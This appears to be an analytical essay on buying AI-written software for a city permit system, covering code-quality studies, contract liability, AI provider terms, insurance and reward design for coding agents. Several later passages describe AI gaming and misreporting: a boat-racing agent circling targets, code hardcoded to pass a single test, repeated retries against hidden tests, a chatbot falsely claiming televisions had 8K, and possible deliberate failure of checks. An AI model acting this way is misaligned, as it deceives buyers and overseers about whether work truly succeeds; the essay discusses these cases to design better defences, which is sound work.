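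Code smells made up 89.3% of the problems the commits introduced. These are signs that code may be hard to maintain, such as an instruction to ignore every error. The commits removed slightly more smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed and more outright errors than they removed.

About 82% of the errors were uses of a name that the code had apparently never defined, a mistake that a scanner can easily flag as soon as the code arrives. One such error, in a popular tool called Firecrawl, crashed the program whenever the affected code ran, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix it. A functional test that never ran that code would have passed. Because a scan can catch such a fault on delivery, a buyer that skipped the scan might struggle to call the fault latent. The errors were concentrated in 1,650 commits, about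 one in 180, so scanning every delivery makes more sense than scanning a sample.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the projects' latest versions. That figure counts a problem as gone if someone deleted the file containing it. In a manual check of 99 reported problems, about 14% were false alarms. The scanners also can't detect poor overall design or missing documentation, which may make much more work for a later maintainer than an unused variable.

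The study doesn't compare AI with human programmers, so it can't show that AI makes code worse. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for such a comparison. The researchers will have agents redo repairs that people made before 2021, then compare the technical debt in the two versions over successive releases. They have published the design but no results so far.

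Another possible warning sign is a revert, which undoes a change that programmers have already merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Changes per developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The share of changes that were reverts did not rise.

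This is decent evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but much weaker evidence about deferred costs. Programmers revert a change when it causes obvious trouble soon after they merge it, so they would not revert forty working copies of a fee rule. He and colleagues also note that their measures do not cover defects, outages or maintainability.

### If changes become cheap

Perhaps the city should stop paying for tidy code if an agent can find and edit all forty copies of the fee rule in a few minutes. Few buyers care whether object code is readable, because they can regenerate it from the source code. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes a shift toward treating code as an intermediate product, which agents keep regenerating and revising while people define the goals, limits and responsibilities.

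Some evidence supports this argument. When agents in SWE-Maintain succeeded with both their own code and the developers' code as the starting point, they used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on their own. At the company that He and colleagues studied, average spending on the agent Claude Code reached $856 a month per developer, or about $19 per change, which is far less than a programmer's time would cost.

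For the permit system, the careful build's yearly saving would have to fall by 81%, to about 11,600, for it to only break even. Cheaper maintenance could conceivably cause that, but agents can also make careful work cheaper. If they cut both the 80,000 extra cost and the 60,000 yearly saving by 80%, the extra care would cost 16,000 and save 12,000 a year, so it would still pay for itself in 16 months. The city should give up on tidy code only if AI lowers the cost of maintaining messy code much faster than the cost of keeping code tidy.

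AI may also help least with older systems, which need it most. In projects started since 2022 at the same company, output per developer rose by about 44% after the developers adopted AI. In older projects it rose by 12%, too little to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used newer technology, so age may not be the whole reason. Still, a buyer with a ten-year-old system shouldn't assume that an agent will make the old shortcuts in its code harmless.

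The other objection is that someone still has to understand the system and answer for it. Suppose an agent saves a programmer time by changing the fee rule in all forty places, but a city official has to approve the result. At five minutes per edit, the official needs 200 minutes to check the tangled version and five to check the tidy one, where the rule appears once. If a resident disputes a fee, the city also has to explain which rule it applied and why, which is harder if the copies no longer match.

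When there are more changes to review, people seem to review a smaller share of them. In He and colleagues' study, the number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The pattern in open-source projects is less clear. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for others, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

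Good regression tests reduce how much code people need to read, so the two sides of this argument partly agree on what a buyer should ask for. But the city cannot learn from tests whether a rule is the one the council intended, or why a programmer made an exception to it. If the city expects agents to do most of its maintenance, it could reasonably pay less for short functions and more for tests and a written record of decisions. It should also ask the contractor to name a person who has read each important change and can explain it.

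## Who is liable for AI-delivered work under current contracts

Suppose that six months after the permit system goes live, the city discovers that it overcharges anyone who applies for two permits on the same day, and that a coding agent wrote the faulty lines. Whether anyone but the city has to correct them depends mostly on what the city bought:

| What the city bought | Example | Who must correct a defect found after six months |
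|---|---|---|
| Software from a supplier that uses AI | A contractor delivers the permit system, and agents wrote most of the code | The contractor, if its warranty is still running |
| Access to an agent | A city employee tells an agent to write the system | The city |
| An agent's results | A firm's agent checks applications, and the city pays for each one | The firm, but only if the contract covers results that turn out to be wrong later |

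### A supplier that uses AI

An ordinary warranty covers the software, however the contractor produced it. If the contractor promised that the system would match its specification for a year, it has to repair the fee calculation whether a person or an agent wrote it. With a 90-day warranty, the city is three months too late to claim the repair.

Most contracts seem to have no terms specific to AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that a search of more than 670 technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 found such terms were rare. The search covered publicly filed agreements, which may not resemble a city's contracts. Bloomberg Law criticises lawyers for being slow to deal with AI's risks, but for defects, the lack of an AI clause probably helps the buyer because it leaves the contractor with no special excuse.

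Some suppliers want to limit their liability. According to Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, they argue that AI output is unpredictable and depends heavily on what the customer provides. They also say that open-ended liability is out of proportion to their fees, particularly when the damage appears long after delivery.

The law firm suggests that each side bear the risks it controls. The supplier is responsible for meeting the specification and acceptance criteria, using approved AI tools, and testing the result properly. The customer is responsible for the data and instructions it supplied, its own later changes, and any use outside the agreed purpose. So the contractor would have to repair a security hole that was in the code at delivery, but the city would bear the risk if it had changed the code without testing it again.

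Ordinary warranties have similar exclusions, but coding agents make the exclusion for later changes more important. A city with its own coding agent might change the permit system every week, and after six months the contractor could plausibly blame a defect on one of those changes. The city should keep the delivered version for comparison.

The exclusion for the customer's data could also cover more than the city expects. Suppose the city's old fee table contains a mistake, and an AI agent copies it into the new system. A human analyst might have noticed that the fee for a garage was higher than the fee for a house and asked about it. The contract could require the contractor to report apparent errors like this, so that bad data from the city isn't a complete defence.

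Liability caps may matter more than either exclusion. Morgan Lewis would keep ordinary defects under the contract's general cap, which is often equal to the price. If agents cut the price of the permit system from 1,000,000 to 300,000, a cap equal to the price falls with it, but a failure would harm the city as much as before. The city could base the cap on what a failure would cost it, though the contractor would charge for the extra risk.

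In SCL's *Outsourcing Contracts and AI* (2026), lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright write that a supplier with little power to negotiate with its AI provider may pass the provider's terms on to the customer. The city should refuse those terms for anything the contractor delivers, because they contain almost no promises about the work.

### What AI providers promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company provides its services and their outputs "as is" and "without warranty of any kind". OpenAI, in its services agreement of May 2025, promises that its services will match their documentation, but not "that defects will be corrected". The main terms are similar:

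| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check the output | The customer | The customer |
| Usual limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event that caused the liability |
| Third-party claims the company covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Notice of a change in published prices | Up to 30 days | 14 days |

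OpenAI's updated terms, dated 1 January 2026, still make fees non-refundable by default and limit liability to 12 months of payments, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Other AI companies seem to offer much the same. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which draws on data from the contract-rating company TermScout, concludes that vendors often set terms that favour themselves.

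These caps can be low. At the $856 a month per developer that He and colleagues reported for Claude Code, a contractor with five programmers would pay about $51,000 a year. OpenAI bases its cap on the fees paid in the period before the event that caused the liability. If that event was the agent writing the faulty code at the end of the contractor's first month as a customer, the cap would be about $4,300.

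Before the cap matters, a contractor would usually have to show that the provider broke a promise, and an ordinary bug in an agent's code breaks none of the promises above. So if the contractor spends 60,000 repairing the permit system under its warranty, it will probably bear the whole cost.

That seems a reasonable result for the city. The contractor chose the agent and could test its code before delivery, so it has as much reason to be careful as if its own staff had written it. But a small contractor may not be able to afford the repair. It also takes a risk by promising eight years of maintenance for a flat fee, because its AI provider can raise prices at a few weeks' notice.

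### When the city instructs an agent itself

If a city employee uses an AI agent to write the permit system, the same provider terms apply directly to the city. Nobody else has to investigate the overcharging, fix it or compensate anyone. The city has taken over the contractor's job of testing the software, and it pays for any defects the tests miss.

The repair may cost no more than the $19 or so per change in He and colleagues' study, but the consequences are more expensive. If the system overcharged 400 residents by 50 each, the city owes them 20,000 and has to find out who they are.

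An ordinary warranty might not have covered that 20,000, since many contracts entitle the buyer only to a repair. As AI agents make repairs cheaper, a promise only to fix the code is worth less to the buyer. When the city hires a contractor, it should therefore also ask the contractor to trace any affected records and pay for correcting them.

### A provider that sells an agent's results

Suppose a firm's agent checks permit applications for a city and works out the fees. The city receives thousands of separate decisions instead of a piece of software to inspect. A promise about the agent's average performance may not cover any particular decision. If the firm promises 99% accuracy and the agent handles 10,000 applications in six months, it can get 100 of them wrong without breaking the contract. The city needs a separate clause that requires the firm to correct each error the city reports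 and allows enough time to report errors found months later.

Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, reports that more deals now include accuracy thresholds and require vendors to put things right when outputs fall short. Vendors are resisting some of the buyers' demands. Shelkey, a partner at Morgan Lewis, bases this on deals seen in practice, not a survey, so it is hard to tell how common these terms are.

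Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) covers a related case, in which a company hires an integrator to build and sometimes run agents on the company's own systems. The law firm separates four kinds of promise:

| Promise | What it might cover in the permit office |
|---|---|
| Implementation | The agent is ready by 1 June, with documentation and training |
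| Operation | Someone responds within an hour if the agent stops working |
| Agent performance | The agent completes 90% of applications without passing them to a clerk |
| Business outcome | Applicants wait five days on average instead of fifteen |

The last promise is closest to what the city wants but the hardest to enforce. If clerks take a week to approve the agent's recommendations, the integrator can blame them for the delay. Mayer Brown would excuse the integrator only if it promptly reported the problem, tried to limit the effect and showed that the delay caused the missed target.

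The cause of an error can be hard to prove when the agent itself makes the decisions. If delivered software such as the permit system miscalculates a fee, a programmer can find the wrong line even if nobody knows why the agent wrote it. A running agent's mistake may not trace to any line of code. The Norton Rose Fulbright lawyers write in SCL that the usual duty to find and remove the root cause may be impossible to meet, and that a remedy could require a major overhaul of the AI.

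Acceptance tests also have to change, because an agent may handle the same application differently on two occasions. Mayer Brown suggests testing against an agreed set of cases with a minimum score. The set has to be large to reliably catch an agent that falls just short. Suppose the city requires 99% accuracy and the agent's true rate is 98.5%. The agent has about a 42% chance of passing a test of 200 cases, but only about a 3% chance with 2,000.

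The city should keep those test cases when the contract ends so it can use them to compare a replacement with the original. Mayer Brown also recommends that the integrator agree at signing to hand over the agent's prompts, settings, custom code and operating instructions. Even then, a new supplier may be unable to use the old supplier's proprietary AI.

### Paying for each result

Under outcome-based pricing, the buyer pays when the agent achieves a defined result. Intercom, for example, launched its customer-service agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left without asking for more help. It therefore counted as resolved even if the customer left believing a wrong answer. If the mistake was discovered six months later, the buyer would need another clause in the contract to get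 a refund.

Even a full refund may cover only a small part of the cost of correcting errors. If the city pays 2 per application and 100 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, it gets back 200, but correcting them at 50 each would cost 5,000. A duty to redo the work and pay for the consequences of the errors protects the city much better.

Payment can also depend on whether a result lasts. In a hypothetical example from Mayer Brown, each second cut from a process is worth $100 a month to the company, and the integrator receives $50 of that for some period. If the saving shrinks from 20 seconds to five, the monthly payment falls from $1,000 to $250. This gives the integrator a reason to keep the agent working well, at least until the payments end. But the integrator would be paid the same if the agent's decisions were faster but worse, so the contract also needs a measure of accuracy.

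### The US government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the US government, now has a standard clause for buying AI based on large language models. The draft it published in March 2026 also covered AI that a contractor used to perform its work, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). The agency sought formal comments on a revised draft in June (Holland & Knight, 2026).

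The final version of the GSA's AI acquisition policy took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, and formal rulemaking is still to come. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the policy normally exempts AI that contractors use internally, so a federal agency that buys software written with a coding agent will usually have to rely on the ordinary warranty.

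GSA's AI contract clause overrides conflicting terms of service when the government buys the AI itself, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Its main purpose is to protect government data rather than to require anyone to correct bad results. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that degrades performance. If the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

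*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause by combining notice of a model change with access to the new model and their own tests of it. With such a clause, the permit office could run its 2,000 test cases on the new model before the firm switched to it.

### Insurance and its exclusions

A promise to correct defects is worth little if the supplier cannot pay, so buyers often require insurance. For software, the most relevant kind is usually professional liability insurance, which covers clients' losses from a firm's mistakes. These policies generally cover only claims made while they are in force, so the contractor must still be insured when the city makes its claim, as well as when the agent writes the code.

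Some insurers are now reluctant to cover AI. Mack (2026) argues in *Contracts Covering Risk As Insurance Retreats from AI Exposure* that contracts have begun to take over part of insurance's role as a result. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a similar exclusion in a professional liability policy would matter more to the city. A contractor could hold the required amount of cover under a policy that excludes everything an agent wrote, so the city should ask to see the exclusions as well as the insurance certificate.

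Other insurance covers AI performance directly. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover for AI companies' performance guarantees since 2018. The AI company promises a measurable result, such as an error rate below 2%, and the insurance covers agreed losses if the AI misses it. This could work for an agent that checks permit applications, because the two sides can count its errors. A promise that agent-written code will be cheap to change would be much harder to insure, because an insurer would need the same proof of quality that a court does.

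## Applying the same mechanisms to AI agents

A contractor that wants its retention back will repair defects, and one that has to run the system has reason to build it well. But a coding agent has no money to lose and no future contracts to win. It may also keep no memory between tasks, so when the council next changes the fees, the agent may have no record that it wrote the forty copies of the fee rule.

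Something still determines how carefully an agent works, and there are three places to influence it:

| Where | Who controls it | Example for the permit system |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives on the firm | The buyer, through the contract | The contractor loses 100,000 if the code proves hard to change |
| Rewards in training | The AI company | The company scores its model partly on how well later changes go |
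| Checks at delivery | The buyer or the contractor | The city runs tests that the agent has not seen |

Contract terms such as warranties and retentions give a contractor reason to choose a careful AI agent and check its work, but they don't apply to the agent itself.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In reinforcement learning, an AI company scores a model's actions using a rule called the reward function, then adjusts the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would set the worker's reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify everything that matters.

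Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets for points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

They also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about measured and unmeasured tasks. A self-driving car's speed is easy to reward, but its courtesy to other drivers is not, so the designer may do better to reward speed less strongly than it could. For a coding agent, a strong reward for passing tests could outweigh a weaker, noisier reward for clear code. The reason for neglecting unmeasured work is slightly different, though. A contractor skimps on it because care costs money, whereas training doesn't reinforce care that has no effect on the agent's score.

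Human workers and AI agents differ in how they handle what a contract leaves out. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and there is a vase in the way. The worker will walk around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Law and custom supply the missing terms for the human worker, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think outside penalties are hard to apply to an AI. They propose building AI that predicts what a community would judge wrong and counts it as a loss.

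Language models have since made part of this easier. Their training data includes plenty of advice against copying the same rule into forty places, so a model can probably recognise that a buyer wouldn't want such duplication. Whether the model avoids it depends on what else its training rewarded.

An agent is easier to deal with than a contractor in one respect, because it has no profit to protect. The city has to pay a contractor for extra care that costs 80,000, because the contractor would otherwise skip the work and keep the money. If someone asks an agent for tidy code and can check the result, the agent has no obvious reason to refuse. The firm is still tempted to skimp, because it pays for the agent's computing time.

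### Tests the agent cannot see

An agent told to make the tests pass may do so without solving the problem. If the only test checks that the fee for a 40-square-metre extension is 310, code that returns 310 for that size and nonsense for every other size will pass. The city can catch this with tests of other sizes that are hidden from the agent.

Hidden tests work on contractors too, but agents can try again much faster. Suppose a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing the hidden tests, and the agent submits a different faulty version after each failure. The chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is

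1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

An agent might make twenty attempts in an afternoon, while a human team might take months. The city should therefore limit the number of attempts, or keep a final set of tests that it uses only once. An agent's lack of memory helps, because a new session won't know the hidden tests unless someone has left them in the project's files or the AI company has trained its model on them.

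The tests also need to accumulate. In the SWE-Maintain benchmark, agents that couldn't run the earlier tests often left them failing. At the company whose developers reached 44 changes a month each, a team of five would make 220. If 1% of those broke something older, the system would gain about two faults a month. The agent should therefore be able to run most of the earlier tests and repair what it breaks, but it should not be able to edit the tests.

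### Proofs as acceptance tests

A formal proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester thought of. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit AI particularly well, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects any invalid proof. It therefore doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense, and the buyer doesn't have to trust the agent or threaten it.

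Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest demonstration so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB would make the program fail, and found hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed.

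The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The checker can process proofs that are too long for any official to read.

The buyer has to read what the proof covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the guarantees apply to 239 specified entry points and to a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor. A city's servers are more likely to use x86 processors. Proofs are becoming possible for x86 too. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes one that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux.

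A more important limit is that the permit system can charge the wrong fee without crashing, because of an error called a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The company tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

A proof can rule out logic bugs if someone has written down exactly what the program should do. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, matches the published standard. A council's fee schedule is precise enough for a similar proof, which would cover every application, including the one in 10,000 that 500 test cases would probably miss.

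The schedule itself could still be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. If the city leaves the charity discount out of the schedule, the proof will confirm that charities pay the full fee.

A proof also doesn't show that code is easy to change. Code with forty copies of a fee rule can be proved correct, even though every copy must be updated when the fee changes. But proofs make the copies less dangerous, because if an agent later updates only 39 of them, it won't be able to prove that the system matches the new fee schedule, and the city will learn of the mistake before any resident does. This works only if the contractor hands over the specification and the proof tools along with the code.

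### Paying for more checks only when they help

Checks that need a person can be expensive. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) works out when a buyer should pay for them. In the paper's setup, an AI provider could charge for its best model and secretly run a cheaper one. The buyer sees only the results, so the contract has to make using the better model more profitable for the provider.

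The buyer starts with a cheap check, and its result determines whether to pay for a second, more thorough one. The provider knows these rules in advance. If *T*ᵢ is the payment it expects when it uses model *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the cost of running that model, the provider picks the model with the highest *T*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ. To secure the best model, *n*, the buyer has to set payments so that

*T*ₙ − *c*ₙ ≥ *T*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ

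for every other model. The buyer looks for the cheapest way to do this, counting the cost of the checks. It can withhold payment but cannot fine the provider.

Saig and colleagues tried this with six OpenAI models on 500 real software issues from the SWE-Bench benchmark. They calculated the contracts from recorded success rates rather than a live trial. GPT-5 solved 65% of the issues at a cost of about $140, while GPT-5 mini solved 59.8% for about $18. That makes it hard for a buyer to ensure that the provider uses GPT-5, because substituting the mini model saves the provider about $122 and gives nearly the same results.

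In the basic version, the buyer checks two issues and can then pay to check eight more. The researchers prove that in settings like this one, the best contract needs to pay for only one combination of results. Their success rates then give these figures:

| When the buyer makes the extra checks | What earns the payment | Expected payment | Average number of extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Solving both of the first two issues | $797 | 0 |
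| After two failures | Failing both, then solving all eight | $379 | 1.0 |
| After two successes | Solving all ten | $216 | 3.4 |

More checks make it harder for the cheaper model to earn the payment by luck, so the buyer can pay less. Checking after two successes is the cheapest policy if each check costs less than about $68. Between about $68 and $427, checking after two failures is cheaper, since GPT-5 produces two failures only 12% of the time. Above about $427, the extra checks aren't worth buying. Saig and colleagues report the same sequence of policies.

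I wouldn't copy these contracts exactly. The middle one gives the provider a reason to fail the first two issues on purpose, which the model doesn't include as a possibility. The last one pays about $16,000 with a probability of 1.3%, and few firms would accept that risk.

Random checks raise a similar problem. In theory, the buyer can always save money by checking less often and offering a larger payment when it does check, so there is generally no best contract. Saig and colleagues show that a best contract does exist if a check may lower the payment but never raise it, which is a realistic restriction. A retention that the city pays unless an inspection finds a problem meets this restriction.

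The study's idea is useful for the permit system, even though the study is about cheap models, not deferred costs. The city could scan every delivery automatically and pay an outside programmer to read the code when the scan finds unusual growth or duplication. The programmer should also read a few deliveries at random, because an agent can make bad code look clean to a scanner.

### Judging work by what happens next

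With agents, the city may be able to judge a contractor's work without waiting for a retention period to end. After delivery, the city could have fresh agents attempt 100 small changes that the contractor hasn't seen, each within a fixed budget. At the roughly $19 per change mentioned earlier, this would cost about $1,900.

Having agents attempt many changes would solve much of the problem with a trial by one outside programmer. Suppose agents attempt 100 changes on each build, completing each change with a probability of 60% on the careful build and 40% on the quick build, and a build passes if they complete at least 50. The careful build then fails about 2% of the time and the quick build about 97%. With a retention of 100,000, careful work raises the amount the contractor can expect to receive by about 96,000, which is more than the 80,000 it costs. If agents attempted only one change,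 the increase would be only 20,000.

The 60% and 40% figures are invented, and the real gap may be much smaller. In SWE-Maintain, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code, provided their own code had passed the earlier tests. If that also held for large systems, the test would not distinguish the two builds, though tidy code would matter less to a city that used agents for maintenance.

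AI companies can apply the same principle in training. Many train their models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People usually give these ratings before they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a model for making people too optimistic. In their alternative, a second model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating.

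They tested both methods on chatbots that advised shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which ones had it. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions did. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase −1 if it lacked the required feature. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option, and buying nothing scored 0. A study with 200 people gave these averages:

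| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper's rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shopper's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is much like an acceptance test that both builds of the permit system pass. The difference appeared only afterwards, and training on later consequences largely removed the problem.

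The simulation can be imperfect. Liang and colleagues explain that it mainly has to be independent of what the chatbot tells the shopper, so that the chatbot can't improve its rating by distorting the forecast. For code, an AI company could replace much of the simulation with a real test by having another agent make the next change and checking whether that change works.

The study tested small, older models giving shopping advice, so it is only indirect evidence about coding agents. Published results from training agents to write maintainable code are hard to find. If an AI company rewarded a code-quality score in training, it would probably get the cosmetic changes described earlier, because training would reinforce whatever raised the score most easily. Rewarding agents when later changes to their code succeed seems safer.

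### Scoring an agent on its own later work

Bundling goes further than a retention by making the builder bear the later costs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar parallel with contract theory. If an agent's unverifiable decisions matter most to a firm's profit, the best solution may be to sell the firm to the agent. An AI can't buy a firm, but its reward could depend on the results of the whole activity. For example, a company could base a photo-tagging system's reward on the social network's growth and bad publicity as well as the accuracy of its tags.

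For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is a chain of tasks in which the agent builds a feature and then makes a series of changes to its own code. The AI company bases the reward on the whole chain. The agent doesn't need to remember the first task, because training links the later results to the earlier choices.

The chain of tasks has to be long enough for careful work to save more effort than it takes. Suppose putting the fee rule in one place takes an extra 3,000 tokens and saves 1,000 each time the fees change. It saves tokens overall only after more than three fee changes. If one task in five involves fees, the chain needs more than 15 later tasks on average, while SWE-Maintain's episodes contain only two. Longer chains cost more to run, and they make it harder to tell which early choice caused a later success.

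Hart's warning that bundling also rewards cuts in unmeasured quality applies here. An agent rewarded for keeping later changes cheap might leave out helpful error messages or reject unusual applications, since a system that does less is easier to maintain. Hidden tests can protect only the qualities that someone thought to test. The AI company could also follow Holmstrom and Milgrom and keep the reward for saving tokens fairly weak.

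An agent that always maintains its own code might also learn a style that only the same model can follow. Having other models, and sometimes people, make the later changes would discourage this and show whether a city could switch to another AI provider.

The city can't run this training itself, but it can influence the firms that do. If buyers compared agents on the cost of later changes as well as on how many tasks they complete, AI companies would have a commercial reason to train agents to keep that cost low. A contractor that has promised eight years of maintenance for a flat fee already has reason to make that comparison.

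### Records for the next agent

An agent without memory loses the reasons for its decisions when the session ends, unless something records them. So the maintenance problem a city had when its contractor's staff left can arise after every task an agent completes.

Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, call the result cognitive debt, meaning that people gradually stop understanding why the software works as it does. They summarise two round-tables in Singapore and New York in 2026, each with roughly 30 to 40 researchers and practitioners. Industry participants said they were putting more effort into maintaining specifications, prompts and records of agents' steps alongside the code. Their accounts show what some well-informed firms are doing, but not whether it reduces maintenance costs.

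Agents probably need such records as much as people do. For the permit system, a new session could start from a short map of the main parts and the rules each must follow.

*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) describes an approach that makes the specification more important than the code. Agents generate the code from a structured specification and can regenerate it when the specification changes. The specification covers what the system must do, its quality limits, rules that no change may break, and the system's overall structure. The city could give this specification to another supplier's agent, which would make the city less dependent on the first supplier.

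Alenezi cites reductions of 73% in security defects and 50% in time to market, but these figures come from individual case studies and don't measure the cost of later changes. The approach also fails if someone changes the code without updating the specification. Roychoudhury and colleagues report discussions of making specifications executable, so that a computer can detect when the code no longer matches them.

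A log of everything the agent did would be a poor substitute for these records. It might run to thousands of pages, and the next agent would have to search it for the few decisions that matter. A short note that fees always round down because of a legal settlement, with a link to the settlement, is much more useful. The link matters because an agent can write a plausible reason that isn't true. A city official should also confirm any reason that depends on law or policy.

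The city can test these records almost as it would test a human contractor's. It could give one group of fresh agents only the code and another group both the code and the records, then compare how many changes each group completes. A person should also try to use the records to explain a few disputed fees.
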